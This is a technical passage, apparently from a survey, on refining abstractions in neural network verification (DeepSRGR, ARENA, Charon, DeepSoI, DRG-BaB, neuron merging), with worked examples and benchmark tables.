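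When DeepPoly runs again, it has to keep the ranges from the linear programs instead of replacing them with its own, which could be looser. The tightened ranges apply only to one rival class. DeepSRGR has to discard them when it moves on to the next, because a counterexample for that class may lie outside them.

The soundness proof assumes exact arithmetic. The implementation ignores rounding errors, because linear programming that accounts for them was too slow for the experiments.

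Even when the proof fails, the tightened input ranges limit the share of inputs that can violate the property. In the example, after the linear programs and before the second run of DeepPoly, these ranges form a box with area 1/3 inside a square with area 4, so at most one twelfth of the inputs violate the property. Yang and colleagues use this limit to verify quantitative robustness, which allows the network to misclassify a small share of the region. They tested it on three ACAS Xu networks with five inputs each, at radii slightly too large for DeepPoly to verify, and divided each input region into 32 pieces. DeepSRGR's upper bound on the misclassified share was at most half of DeepPoly's in more than 90% of the runs, and less than a tenth of it in more than 75%.

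### A smaller range can allow new behaviours

Although the ranges only get tighter each round, DeepPoly does not guarantee that the new abstraction lies inside the previous one. It chooses a neuron's lower line based on the neuron's range, so a tighter range can switch the line from one slope to the other.

Yang and colleagues show this with a single ReLU. For the range [−2, 3], DeepPoly uses the lower line z, because the positive part of the range is longer. For the smaller range [−2, 1], it uses the lower line 0. At z = 1, the larger range allows outputs between 1 and 1.8 and the smaller one allows outputs between 0 and 1, so shrinking the range adds outputs, such as 0, that were previously excluded. A relaxation that keeps both lower lines avoids this problem, because the triangle it forms over a smaller range always lies inside the triangle over a larger one.

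Kleene's fixed-point theorem, the usual way to show that repeated refinement converges to a limit, requires that a smaller starting region always gives a smaller result. Without this condition, Yang and colleagues prove a weaker statement. There are finitely many ways to choose the lower lines, so if the loop ran forever, at least one combination would recur infinitely often. The abstractions computed with that combination shrink steadily towards a limit. The sequence as a whole may keep moving between finitely many such limits, but it converges to a single one if the neurons eventually stop switching lower lines.

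DeepSRGR can converge without proving the property, because the limit may still contain spurious points. Unlike neuron splitting, it is therefore incomplete no matter how many rounds it runs.

### Results on handwritten digits

Yang and colleagues tested DeepSRGR on fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They first searched for the largest radius at which DeepSRGR and DeepPoly could each prove robustness, using three images on each of seven networks. DeepSRGR reached a larger radius in all 21 cases. The gain ranged from about 10% on one image, with a network of nine layers of 200 neurons, to about 38% on another, with six layers of 20.

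They then fixed a difficult radius for each of four networks and ran both tools on 50 images. These results date from 2020.

| Network (layers × neurons) | Radius | Proved by DeepPoly | Proved by DeepSRGR | Average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 100 | 0.037 | 14 | 35 | 781 s | 3,384 s |
| 6 × 100 | 0.026 | 19 | 31 | 1,689 s | 7,508 s |
| 6 × 200 | 0.021 | 14 | 25 | 6,178 s | 23,157 s |
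| 9 × 200 | 0.015 | 25 | 36 | 8,960 s | 61,760 s |

Across the four networks, the number of proofs rose from 72 to 127 out of 200. Verification was slow, taking an average of two and a half hours per image on the deepest network and a maximum of 17 hours, on a server that ran up to 96 processes at once.

Linear programming takes most of this time. For one image on the 9 × 200 network, DeepPoly left 987 neurons unstable at the largest radius that DeepSRGR could prove. Including the 784 pixels, the first round for a single rival required 2 × (784 + 987) = 3,542 linear programs, and all nine rivals needed refinement.

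For the runs in the table, the 2020 version of DeepSRGR narrowed the suspect region further by replacing margin ≤ 0 with margin = 0. If the network misclassifies some input in the region, the correct class must tie with a rival somewhere on the straight line from the original image to that input, because scores change continuously. Ruling out all such ties is therefore enough to prove robustness. The version Yang and colleagues published in 2021 omits this step.

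Yang and colleagues compared DeepSRGR only with DeepPoly, which takes very little time. The experiment shows that refinement proves many more properties than DeepPoly, but not whether input or neuron splitting would have proved even more in the same number of hours.

### How many rounds help

On the 3 × 100 network, 15 of the 50 images remained unproved after five rounds. Raising the limit to 20 rounds proved two more, and raising it to 50 proved no others. Some of the remaining images may have real counterexamples, which DeepSRGR does not look for.

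The longer runs did make progress on individual rivals, ruling out 13 further regions (six in the sixth round and one not until the 32nd). This rarely led to a proof, because a single remaining rival is enough to leave an image undecided.

Refinement tended to either speed up or stall. In the 13 regions that the longer runs ruled out, an average of 102.8 unstable neurons became stable, almost half of them in the final round. This makes sense because each neuron that becomes stable tightens the bounds on others. In another 13 regions, which 50 rounds did not rule out, an average of 8.54 neurons became stable. No neuron in these regions changed its lower line or became stable after the ninth round, so refinement failed because it stalled, not because neurons kept switching lines endlessly, which is possible in theory.

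The number of rounds also depends on how close the property is to being false. In the two-neuron network, whose true maximum is 2, one round proved that the output stays below 2.5. For a limit of 2.2, the suspect region is larger at first (x₁ ≥ 0.2), and the proof takes three rounds, which give upper bounds of about 2.57, 2.23 and 2.02. Neuron splitting needs the same three final cases for both limits, because it bounds the output by 2 in each case.

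### A region instead of a counterexample

Yang and colleagues describe their method as "similar in spirit" to CEGAR. They say the fundamental difference is that the constraints of the spurious region guide the refinement, rather than a concrete counterexample, which is "challenging to construct in our setting".

DeepPoly returns only bounds when it fails, but solving each linear program in step 4 gives a value for every input as well as a minimum or maximum. The verifier can run the real network on those values to check whether they form a real counterexample. Yang and colleagues chose not to use these candidates. *ARENA* (Zhong, Ta and Khoo, 2023), a successor to DeepSRGR, added a check of this kind.

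Using the region has an advantage over using a single point, because ruling out the region eliminates all the spurious counterexamples for one rival at once. In the two-neuron network, tightening the ranges for x₁ ≥ 0.5 eliminated both (1, 1) and (1, −1), whereas splitting the second neuron eliminated only (1, 1).

The region restricts the inputs that DeepSRGR has to consider, but it is less useful for deciding which neurons to refine. DeepSRGR tightens every input and every unstable neuron, whether or not they contribute to the failure. At a single point, a verifier can compare each neuron's relaxed value with its real value and see where the gap arises. If just a few neurons caused the failure, this comparison could have let DeepSRGR skip many of its 3,542 linear programs.

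DeepSRGR also does not meet the strict definition of CEGAR, under which each refinement must rule out the counterexample that prompted it. With the limit of 2.2 in the two-neuron network, the point (1, 1) is a spurious counterexample before the first round, and only the third round rules it out. Still, DeepSRGR uses the violated property to determine the new ranges, unlike methods that tighten ranges over the whole input region or choose splits by their average effect.

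### Later work

According to Zhong and colleagues, DeepSRGR stalls because it relaxes each neuron separately. ARENA instead uses constraints that link several neurons, a technique from the earlier verifier PRIMA. It divides the unstable neurons in each layer into overlapping groups of three and computes joint constraints for each group. To compute them, PRIMA splits the region by the sign of a neuron's input, describes each part more exactly, then encloses all the parts in a single convex region. This keeps some of the precision of splitting without creating separate cases to verify.

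In their illustration, one of these constraints is z₁ + z₂ − 2y₁ − 2y₂ ≥ −2, where z₁ and z₂ are the inputs of two ReLUs and y₁ and y₂ are their outputs. It limits the sum of the outputs to 0.5(z₁ + z₂) + 1, whereas the separate upper lines in the two-neuron network only limit it to 0.5(z₁ + z₂) + 2. The tighter constraint happens to hold in that network too. Since z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ there, it bounds the output by x₁ + 1, which is at most 2, the true maximum. This one joint constraint therefore proves the property without refinement.

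ARENA also saves time by refining for several rivals together. Linear programs cannot express "rival A or rival B wins", so ARENA encloses the suspect regions of two to five rivals in one convex region. This is less precise because the convex region also contains points outside the original regions. In an example with three classes, DeepPoly's lower bound on both margins is −0.2. Refining for one rival raises the bound on its margin to 0.7, while refining for both at once raises the two bounds to only 0.2. Both bounds are still positive, which proves robustness with one refinement instead of two. ARENA uses this shortcut only after it has ruled out a rival individually in at most two rounds.

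It also handles the rivals in the reverse of DeepSRGR's order, starting with the largest suspect region. If it cannot rule out that region, the proof fails, and work on the others would be wasted.

Zhong and colleagues compared ARENA with their reimplementation of DeepSRGR on ten networks that classify digits or small colour photographs. On average, ARENA settled 15.8% more images in comparable time. Part of this gain comes from finding real counterexamples, which DeepSRGR cannot do. On two fully connected digit networks, counterexamples accounted for 5 of the 68 images ARENA settled on one and 7 of the 84 it settled on the other.

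Zhong and colleagues state in their conference abstract that ARENA verifies more images than α-β-CROWN, the branch-and-bound verifier. This was true of α-β-CROWN's August 2022 version on a medium-sized convolutional digit network, where ARENA proved 66 images robust and α-β-CROWN proved 30. But ARENA took an average of 1,626 seconds per image, while α-β-CROWN took 2.9 seconds on a graphics processor. When Zhong and colleagues repeated the tests with the November 2022 version, ARENA settled on average only 79.3% as many images as α-β-CROWN on seven of the networks. On others, α-β-CROWN increased its lead by encoding ReLUs exactly.

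Other researchers have continued to look for ways to tighten ranges with less computation, whether or not they use the violated property. *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024) seeks the tightest possible range for each neuron in the hidden layers. Its optimisation problems include binary variables that record whether each ReLU is active, which makes them more precise than linear programs but harder to solve. If ranges hold over the whole input region, a verifier can reuse them for every rival class, which it cannot do with DeepSRGR's ranges.

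*Clip-and-Verify* (2025) explains that branch-and-bound verifiers usually avoid updating all the ranges because doing so takes far more computation than the tighter relaxation saves. Hidden neurons outnumber the outputs in a property by several orders of magnitude. The paper proposes two methods that use linear constraints and need less computation. One shrinks the input region, which improves the relaxation throughout the network. The other tightens neuron ranges directly, using a specialised form of coordinate ascent, which optimises one variable at a time.

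The ranges in DeepSRGR's example can be tightened without a solver. Given the constraint x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ −3, x₁ can be at most 0 because x₂ is at least −1, and x₂ can be at most −2/3 because x₁ is at least −1. DeepSRGR obtained the same input ranges from linear programs. Interval arithmetic then gives the range [−1/3, 1] for x₁ − x₂. In deeper networks, a linear program can still give tighter ranges because it uses all the constraints together.

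ARENA computes joint constraints for all unstable neurons, which is slow. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) uses a heuristic to select a small subset of neurons and computes joint bounds only for those, as an alternative to splitting them.

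## Refining neuron ranges from a single spurious counterexample

A single input can show which neurons to split, which DeepSRGR's region cannot. How much it reveals depends on where the input comes from.

### An input from the real network

*Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor et al., 2019) combines a search for counterexamples with over-approximation in a verifier called Charon. Charon first runs gradient descent on the real network to minimize the margin over the strongest rival. If the margin at the best input it finds, x*, is zero or negative, x* is a real counterexample. Otherwise Charon tries to prove the property with an over-approximation. If the proof fails, it splits the input region in two and starts again on each part.

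Charon uses the point x* to choose both the over-approximation and the cut. It computes the distance from x* to the centre of the region, the margin at x*, the size of the network's gradient there and the average width of the region. Learned weights turn these four numbers into decisions. The over-approximation uses either intervals or zonotopes, which are symmetric regions that preserve some of the dependencies between neurons. Charon cuts the region along either the widest input or the one with the most influence on the correct class's score. A value from 0 to 1 sets the position of the cut, from the centre of the region at 0 to x* at 1.

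Anderson and colleagues learned the weights from 12 ACAS Xu properties, using a search that rewarded settings for solving more problems in less time.

Charon finds x* without consulting the over-approximation, so x* is not a spurious counterexample in the CEGAR sense, although it helps to place the cut. It shows where the real network comes closest to a violation, but the approximation may be loosest somewhere else. Suppose f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) on [−1, 1], and the property is that f stays below 1.2. The real maximum is at the two ends, so a successful search returns x* = 1 or x* = −1. Intervals can prove the property after a cut at 0, but not after a cut at 0.5, halfway towards x* = 1, so the best policy in this example is to ignore x* and bisect. A cut through x* itself would leave the interval undivided, and Charon moves such cuts slightly inwards from the edge.

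Gradient descent can miss a real counterexample, so Charon cannot guarantee an exact answer. Anderson and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee, called δ-completeness. If Charon treats any input with a margin of at most δ as a violation, it always terminates with either a proof or such an input.

In their 2019 tests on 585 robustness problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, Charon solved 2.6 times as many problems as ReluVal and 16.6 times as many as Reluplex. Charon found counterexamples for 123 problems, while Reluplex found one and ReluVal none. On properties that hold, ReluVal solved between 35% and 70% of those that Charon solved. This comparison does not isolate the effect of x* on the cuts, because Charon and ReluVal also use different over-approximations.

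### Errors in the relaxed solution

Solving a linear program over the relaxation gives an input and a value for every neuron. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, 2022) uses these values to measure how far each neuron's output is from the correct ReLU output. If z is a neuron's input in the relaxed solution and y is its output, the error is min(y − z, y), which equals y − ReLU(z). The errors sum to zero only if every ReLU is correct, in which case the solution is a real counterexample.

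Their procedure, DeepSoI, looks for the relaxed solution with the smallest sum. It assumes a state, active or inactive, for each ReLU, which makes the sum linear, and then minimises the sum with a linear program. Next, it flips the assumed state of one randomly chosen ReLU and solves again. It always keeps a flip that lowers the sum and sometimes keeps one that raises it, which helps it escape local minima.

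In the two-neuron network with the limit 2.5, DeepSoI cannot reduce the total error to zero. The outputs in a relaxed counterexample must add up to at least 2.5, but the real outputs at the same input add up to at most 2, so the total error is always at least 0.5. The verifier therefore has to split a neuron, which Wu and colleagues choose by its pseudo-impact, a running average of how much the total error changed whenever DeepSoI flipped that neuron.

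In tests on 990 queries with a one-hour limit each, adding DeepSoI while keeping an older rule for choosing splits raised the number of solved queries from 463 to 711. Replacing that rule with pseudo-impact raised it to 730. Most of the improvement therefore came from searching the relaxation rather than from choosing better splits.

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* still describes pseudo-impact as the best heuristic in Marabou, the verifier in which Wu and colleagues implemented it. This weakens Li and colleagues' claim that existing range refinement is "blind", because pseudo-impact has used information from failed relaxations to choose splits since 2022.

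### A counterexample from the linear bound

DRG-BaB, which Li and colleagues presented in March 2026, obtains a counterexample without solving a linear program. They built it into α-β-CROWN, which already computes a linear lower bound, w·x + b, on the margin for every input in the region. A linear function over a box reaches its minimum at a corner. The counterexample x* is the corner where each coordinate takes its lower limit if its coefficient is zero or positive, and its upper limit if its coefficient is negative.

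In the DeepSRGR example, the bound was y₂ − y₁ ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 1.5. Both coefficients are positive, so the bound is lowest at x* = (−1, −1), where it is −0.5. At this point, the real network gives y₁ = ReLU(0) = 0 and y₂ = ReLU(0.5) = 0.5. The real margin is 0.5, so x* is spurious.

Like BaBSR, DRG-BaB runs the real network on its counterexample x* and stops if the violation is real. If x* is spurious, DRG-BaB, unlike BaBSR, uses it to choose which neuron to split. It scores every unstable neuron by its error at x* and splits the one with the highest score.

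Li and colleagues considered two other ways to obtain x*. A linear program finds the exact minimum of the relaxation, but linear programming solvers usually run on CPUs and cannot keep up with a GPU that handles thousands of cases at once. An adversarial attack, like the search in Charon, is fast, but when it fails it returns an input that satisfies the property in the real network and possibly in the relaxation too. The corner, by contrast, violates the property in the linear bound whenever the proof fails.

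### Scoring neurons by their error

When the verifier works backwards from the output, it assigns each neuron a coefficient A, which measures how the neuron's output affects the bound on the margin. If A is negative, a larger output lowers the margin, so the verifier has to use the neuron's upper line. Let z* be the neuron's input when the real network runs on x*. The score is then

|A| × (upper line at z* − ReLU(z*)).

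If A is zero or positive, the score is zero.

In the DeepSRGR example, the neuron behind y₁ has the coefficient −1 and the input 0. Its upper line gives 1 and its ReLU gives 0, so it scores 1, which equals the difference between the real margin of 0.5 and the bound of −0.5. They match because each time the verifier replaces a ReLU with a line, it lowers the margin at x* by |A| times the distance between the line and the ReLU. Before any splits, these amounts add up to the difference between the real margin and the bound, and a neuron's score is the part of this difference that comes from its upper line.

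Li and colleagues illustrate the score with two unstable neurons of equal weight.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Range | [−2, 18] | [−4, 4] |
| Upper line | 0.9z + 1.8 | 0.5z + 2 |
| Input at x* | 8 | 0 |
| Upper line at x* | 9 | 2 |
| ReLU at x* | 8 | 0 |
| Gap | 1 | 2 |

A rule that prioritizes wide ranges would split neuron A, whose range is 20 wide. DRG-BaB splits neuron B, whose range is 8 wide, because B's error at x* is twice A's. Li and colleagues set both weights to 1, but their formula excludes neurons with positive coefficients, so the example only works if both coefficients are −1.

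In this example, DRG-BaB has an advantage over choosing by width but not over BaBSR. Because there is no bias and the coefficient is −1, BaBSR scores each neuron by the largest error of its upper line. This error is 1.8 for neuron A and 2 for neuron B, so BaBSR would split neuron B too. The two-neuron network with the limit 2.5 shows the difference between DRG-BaB and BaBSR better, because BaBSR rates its neurons equally. The linear bound on the margin in that network is 0.5 − x₁, so DRG-BaB constructs x* = (1, −1). Only the first neuron has an error at this point, so DRG-BaB splits it.

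### Why the score ignores the lower line

If A is positive, the bound uses the lower line αz. Li and colleagues leave this line's error out of the score because α-β-CROWN can adjust the slope α, whereas the neuron's range completely determines the upper line. They want to split only for errors that the optimiser cannot reduce.

Adjusting the slope does not make the lower line exact. For the range [−2, 2], the line αx is off by 2α at −2 and by 2(1 − α) at 2, so no slope brings both errors below 1. But these errors need not weaken the bound. Suppose the verifier is computing a lower bound on ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) over [−1, 1]. With the same slope for both neurons, the lower lines αx and −αx cancel, which gives a bound of 0, the true minimum.

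Because the bound is now constant, every input minimises it, and the corner rule gives x* = −1. At x*, the two lower lines are off by α and 1 − α, a total of 1. Including these errors in the score would lead to splitting neurons that need no refinement. A linear program would have returned x = 0, where both errors are zero.

The same reasoning applies to any network with one hidden layer. With the best slopes, the bound is as tight as if every neuron with a positive coefficient were exact, so only upper lines can make a proof fail. In practice the slopes may not be the best ones, because the verifier optimises them for a limited number of steps.

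### Results against BaBSR and FSB

Li and colleagues compared DRG-BaB with BaBSR, which also scores neurons without trial splits, and with FSB, which makes trial splits before choosing. They used three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and one trained on MNIST. A median of zero branches means at least half the queries needed no splits. The last column gives the share of queries on which DRG-BaB did at least as well as BaBSR.

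| Network | Rule | Branches, mean (median) | Seconds, mean (median) | Timeouts | At least as good: branches, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | BaBSR | 1,699 (1) | 9.80 (8.12) | 0% | – |
| | DRG-BaB | 8 (0) | 7.07 (7.04) | 0% | 93%, 98% |
| | FSB | 6 (0) | 10.27 (10.29) | 0% | – |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | BaBSR | 33,533 (5) | 25.18 (4.39) | 3% | – |
| | DRG-BaB | 52,884 (4) | 30.90 (3.04) | 4% | 83%, 93% |
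| | FSB | 19,768 (3) | 19.61 (3.43) | 2% | – |
| CIFAR-10 Base | BaBSR | 63,474 (52) | 40.66 (3.93) | 5% | – |
| | DRG-BaB | 48,757 (50) | 29.37 (3.61) | 4% | 60%, 82% |
| | FSB | 34,936 (32) | 26.11 (4.37) | 3% | – |
| MNIST ConvBig | BaBSR | 911 (0) | 8.53 (0.62) | 1% | – |
| | DRG-BaB | 996 (0) | 9.64 (0.62) | 1% | 99%, 44% |
| | FSB | 651 (0) | 8.40 (0.72) | 1% | – |

Compared with BaBSR, DRG-BaB reduced the mean number of branches by more than 99% on Deep and by 23% on Base, but increased it by 58% on Wide and 9% on MNIST. Li and colleagues attribute the increase on Wide to a few hard queries with very large search trees, which is consistent with the slightly lower median.

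Much of the success on Deep also comes from a few hard queries. BaBSR's median is one branch there, so a minority of the queries account for its mean of 1,699 branches. The mean time fell by only 28%, because most queries on this network take several seconds even without splits.

BaBSR may also have been unusually weak in this test. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the bounding method behind α-β-CROWN. Its verifier needed an average of 205 branches with BaBSR's rule and 41 with FSB on 100 properties of a CIFAR-10 Deep network. Software versions and settings may explain why the figures in this test were 1,699 and 6 instead, but the fall to 8 would be much smaller from a baseline of 205.

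FSB needed fewer branches than DRG-BaB on all four networks, and its mean time was lower on all except Deep. DRG-BaB had the lower median time on all four. DRG-BaB saves time on easy queries by not running trial splits, but FSB's better choices save more time on hard ones.

### How much the counterexample contributes

To find out which parts of the score matter, Li and colleagues replaced them one at a time.

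| Version | Deep: branches, mean (median) | Deep: time | Wide: branches, mean (median) | Wide: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full score at x* | 8 (0) | 7.1 s | 52,884 (4) | 30.9 s |
| Gap at the centre of the input box | 11 (0) | 7.5 s | 79,847 (4) | 45.1 s |
| Intercept of the upper line | 11,385 (0) | 14.9 s | 96,097 (3) | 55.2 s |
| Gradient of the real network instead of A | 310,939 (44) | 212.1 s | 695,209 (984,787) | 398.0 s |

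Measuring the gap at the centre of the box, which requires no counterexample, took only 11 branches on Deep, compared with 8 at x*. Almost all of the gain over BaBSR on this network therefore came from other parts of the score. On Wide, moving from x* to the centre raised the mean by 51%, which is better evidence for using the counterexample. But the median stayed at 4, so the benefit was again limited to hard queries. BaBSR's mean of 33,533 was also lower than that of any version in the table.

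The intercept is the upper line's largest error. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* describes it as a common backup score for neurons whose BaBSR score is extremely small. In a test on one ReLU network, BaBSR alone verified 45.6% of the instances, the intercept alone 45.0% and the two together 46.2%. DRG-BaB's contribution is to evaluate the same upper line at x*.

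The largest loss came from replacing A with the gradient of the real network at x*. An inactive neuron has a gradient of zero there, so its score is zero even if its upper line is far from its ReLU. A can still be nonzero for such a neuron.

Li and colleagues also tested a symmetric score, which counts errors of the lower line. Leaving these errors out reduced the average number of branches from 43,855 to 578 on Base, from 1,334 to 227 on Wide and from 976 to 9 on Deep. These averages cover only queries that both versions solved, so they exclude some of the hardest ones. Total time fell by 70.5% on Base, 33.0% on Wide and 10.5% on Deep.

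They then counted the queries on which each version needed fewer branches.

| Network | Upper line only won | Tie | Symmetric score won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 61 | 34 | 1 |
| Wide | 49 | 47 | 0 |
| Deep | 14 | 86 | 0 |
| Sum of the rows | 124 | 167 | 1 |
| Total printed in the paper | 63 | 133 | 0 |

The printed total matches Wide and Deep alone, so it seems to leave out Base. With Base included, the score that ignores the lower line still wins all but one of the untied queries. This is the paper's clearest result, but it is about which errors to count and doesn't address whether to measure them at a counterexample.

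### Whether a split removes the counterexample

Li and colleagues write that a split refines the abstraction "to exclude the spurious behavior" in the new cases. The split makes the chosen neuron exact, which removes its contribution to the error at x*. But the other neurons' errors remain, and they may be enough for the refined abstraction to still allow x* as a counterexample.

Suppose neurons A and B from the illustration feed the output directly with weight −1, no other neuron contributes an error, and the real margin at x* is 0.5. The relaxation lowers this margin by 3 (1 from A and 2 from B), to −2.5. Splitting neuron B raises it to −0.5, so x* still violates the property in the relaxation. If the real margin is 1.5, the same split raises the relaxed margin from −1.5 to 0.5 and eliminates x*. In this setting, one split is enough only if the errors that remain after it add up to less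 than the real margin.

The corner rule can even return the same point again. For example, adding a copy of each neuron to the two-neuron network doubles its output, so the true maximum becomes 4. Suppose we try to prove that the output stays below 4.5. The relaxation bounds the output by 2x₁ + 4, and the rule gives x* = (1, −1), where the relaxed output is 6. At that point, both copies of the first neuron have input 0, and each contributes an error of 1.

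Fixing one of these copies as inactive changes the bound to 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 3, which reaches its maximum of 5 at (1, −1), so x* is unchanged. Splitting the other copy removes x*. Recomputing that copy's range would also work, since both copies have the same input, but only if the verifier takes the split into account. Wang and colleagues explain in the Beta-CROWN paper that plain bound propagation cannot use a constraint on one neuron to tighten the range of another in this way.

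After a split, x* may also lie outside the case being verified. The corner rule picks x* from the whole input box, but the case contains only inputs that satisfy the earlier splits. Beta-CROWN accounts for these splits by adding each constraint to the bound with an adjustable multiplier. This tightens the bound, but its minimiser may still violate the constraints.

For example, let the linear bound be x₁ + x₂ − 0.1 for inputs in [−1, 1], and suppose an earlier split requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. With a multiplier of 1, the bound becomes (x₁ + x₂ − 0.1) − (x₁ + x₂) = −0.1, the correct minimum for this case. But both coefficients are now zero, so the corner rule gives (−1, −1), which the split excludes. If the real network violates the property at such a point, the counterexample is still valid, because the point belongs to the original input region. Otherwise, the score measures errors at an input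 outside the case being bounded.

Tighter ranges do not guarantee progress at x* either. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* points out that bounds from CROWN, the propagation method behind Beta-CROWN, can become looser when neuron ranges tighten, as DeepPoly's can.

DRG-BaB is still sound and complete, because neuron splitting ends whether or not x* disappears at once. But it meets only half of the strict definition of CEGAR, because the counterexample guides the refinement but the refinement isn't guaranteed to rule it out. Some network refinement has the same limitation. Elboher and colleagues say only that restoring a neuron "might rule out" the counterexample. *Abstraction and Refinement* (2022), by contrast, presents a network refinement designed to exclude a given spurious counterexample.

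## Refining the abstract network by splitting merged neurons

Elboher and colleagues build an abstract network by merging neurons and refine it by splitting some of the merged neurons. To let a proof carry over from the abstract network N̄ to the original network N, they ensure that N̄(x) ≥ N(x) for every input x. Merging arbitrary neurons would not guarantee this, because raising a neuron's value can raise the output through one connection and lower it through another. They therefore start by rewriting the network so that each hidden neuron affects the output in only one direction.

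### Classifying neurons

Every hidden neuron needs two labels. The first is pos if all the neuron's outgoing weights are positive and neg if they are all negative. The second is inc if raising the neuron's value raises the output and dec if lowering its value raises the output.

A neuron with outgoing weights of both signs is neither pos nor neg, so Elboher and colleagues replace it with copies. Each copy keeps all the incoming connections and therefore computes the same value, but the copies divide the outgoing connections among themselves. The rewriting takes two passes:

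1. Replace each hidden neuron with a pos copy, which keeps the positive outgoing weights, and a neg copy, which keeps the negative ones.
2. Label the output neuron inc. Then work backwards through the hidden layers, replacing each neuron with one copy that leads only to inc neurons and another that leads only to dec neurons.

A pos neuron that leads to inc neurons is inc, and one that leads to dec neurons is dec. For neg neurons, the rule is reversed. The rewritten network computes exactly the same output as the original but can have up to four times as many hidden neurons.

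*Abstraction and Refinement* shows that half of this growth is unnecessary. Suppose a neuron has outgoing weights of 2 and −1 to two inc neurons and 4 to a dec neuron. Elboher and colleagues split it into a pos inc copy for the weight 2, a pos dec copy for the weight 4 and a neg dec copy for the weight −1. Both dec copies push the output in the same direction, so one neuron can replace them. Without the pos and neg labels, the network at most doubles in size.

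### Merging two neurons

Two neurons can be merged if they are in the same hidden layer and have the same labels. Each outgoing weight of the merged neuron is the sum of the two original weights. Each incoming weight is the larger of the two original weights if the neurons are labeled inc, and the smaller if they are labeled dec. Elboher and colleagues leave out biases for simplicity, but a bias can follow the same rule as an incoming weight.

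Their example has three neurons, v₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂), v₂ = ReLU(4x₁ − x₂) and v₃ = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂), and the output y = 5v₁ + 3v₂ + 4v₃. All three are pos and inc. When both inputs lie between 0 and 1, each neuron is largest at (1, 0), where the output reaches its true maximum of 5 + 12 + 8 = 25.

Merging v₁ and v₂ gives a neuron with incoming weights 4 and −1 and outgoing weight 8. Merging v₃ into it leaves the incoming weights unchanged and raises the outgoing weight to 12. The abstract network is therefore 12·ReLU(4x₁ − x₂), with a maximum of 48.

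The output of an abstract network can never be lower than that of the original, for the following reasons:

1. If the incoming values are not negative, larger incoming weights give a weighted sum at least as large as either original sum. The ReLU preserves this order, so the merged neuron's value is at least as large as both original values.
2. Because the outgoing weights are sums, the next layer receives what it would receive if both original neurons had risen to the merged value.
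3. Both neurons are inc, so raising them cannot lower the output.

For dec neurons, the smaller incoming weights lower the merged value, which again cannot lower the output. The argument applies to each merge, so merging can continue until every hidden layer has at most four neurons, one for each combination of labels. An ACAS Xu network, with 300 neurons in six hidden layers, shrinks to at most 24 hidden neurons.

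A merge is exact if the two neurons have identical incoming weights. Otherwise the merged neuron can exceed both originals, because it may take one weight from each. For example, merging v₁ and v₃ gives ReLU(2x₁ − 2x₂), which is 1 at (1, 0.5), where v₁ is 0 and v₃ is 0.5.

The inequality holds for all non-negative inputs, not just those in the region of the query, so the construction doesn't need any neuron ranges. But an abstraction this general tends to be loose. Manino, Bessa and Cordeiro (2022), in *Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally-Exact Reconstruction*, show this on a small network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. Keeping 9 ReLUs in the first layer and 55 in the second made the output bounds very wide. The merging in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) does depend on the region, because it combines neurons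 whose values have similar bounds there.

### Why the incoming values must not be negative

The first step of the argument fails for negative incoming values, because multiplying a negative number by a larger weight gives a smaller result. At (−1, −1), the three-neuron network has v₁ = 1, v₂ = 0 and v₃ = 1, so it outputs 9, but the merged network outputs 12·ReLU(−3) = 0. In a small region around this point, a verifier using the merged network could wrongly conclude that the original network's output stays below 5.

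Every hidden layer after the first meets the requirement automatically, since it receives the outputs of ReLUs. The first hidden layer receives the network's inputs, which may be negative. Elboher and colleagues mention the assumption only in the caption to their example, where x₁ and x₂ are themselves outputs of ReLUs. Manino and colleagues need the same assumption for their own abstraction method and describe three ways to meet it:

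- Add a layer that computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) for each input x. Because x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the next layer can recover x from these two values, and the network's output does not change.
- If the inputs are bounded, rescale them so that they are never negative.
- Leave the first hidden layer as it is and merge only from the second one on.

The extra layer adds two ReLUs per input, which is 10 for an ACAS Xu network and 1,568 for a digit image. In the three-neuron example, it raises the merged network's output at (−1, −1) from 0 to 24. Shifting both inputs up by 1 and adjusting the biases to compensate gives 12 at the same point. Both values are safely above the original network's output of 9.

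Other forms of merging have the same problem. *Abstract Neural Networks* (2020) studies merged neurons whose weights are intervals instead of single numbers. It proves that such merging can be unsound if an activation function produces both positive and negative values. In its counterexample, two hidden neurons have values of opposite signs, and each feeds a separate output. After the merge, a single hidden value feeds both outputs through non-negative weights, so the outputs can no longer have opposite signs.

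This also limits the suggestion in *Abstraction and Refinement* that its method could handle any monotonic activation function, such as sigmoid or tanh. Unlike sigmoid outputs, tanh outputs can be negative, so the layer after a tanh would need a correction like the ones above.

### Splitting a merged neuron

Merging sorts the neurons of each layer into groups, with one abstract neuron per group. To refine the network, Elboher and colleagues divide one group in two and recompute the weights from the original network. They state that the refined network N̄′ lies between the other two:

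N̄(x) ≥ N̄′(x) ≥ N(x).

The first inequality holds if one more merge turns N̄′ back into N̄. The second holds because N̄′ comes from merging neurons of N.

The loop always ends if the underlying verifier does. All the merging happens at the start, and each refinement adds one group, so after finitely many steps every neuron is separate again. In the worst case, the method therefore has to solve a query on the rewritten network with all its copied neurons, which may be four times the size of the original network.

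### Choosing the neuron to split off

To choose which neuron to split off, Elboher and colleagues run both the original and the abstract network on the spurious counterexample. They score each original neuron v in an abstract neuron v̄ by multiplying the largest difference between the two neurons' incoming weights by the difference between their values. The neuron with the highest score gets its own group.

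Suppose we want to prove that the output in the three-neuron example never exceeds 40. The fully merged network outputs 48 at (1, 0), but this counterexample is spurious because the original network outputs 25 there. The abstract neuron has incoming weights 4 and −1, so its value at this input is 4.

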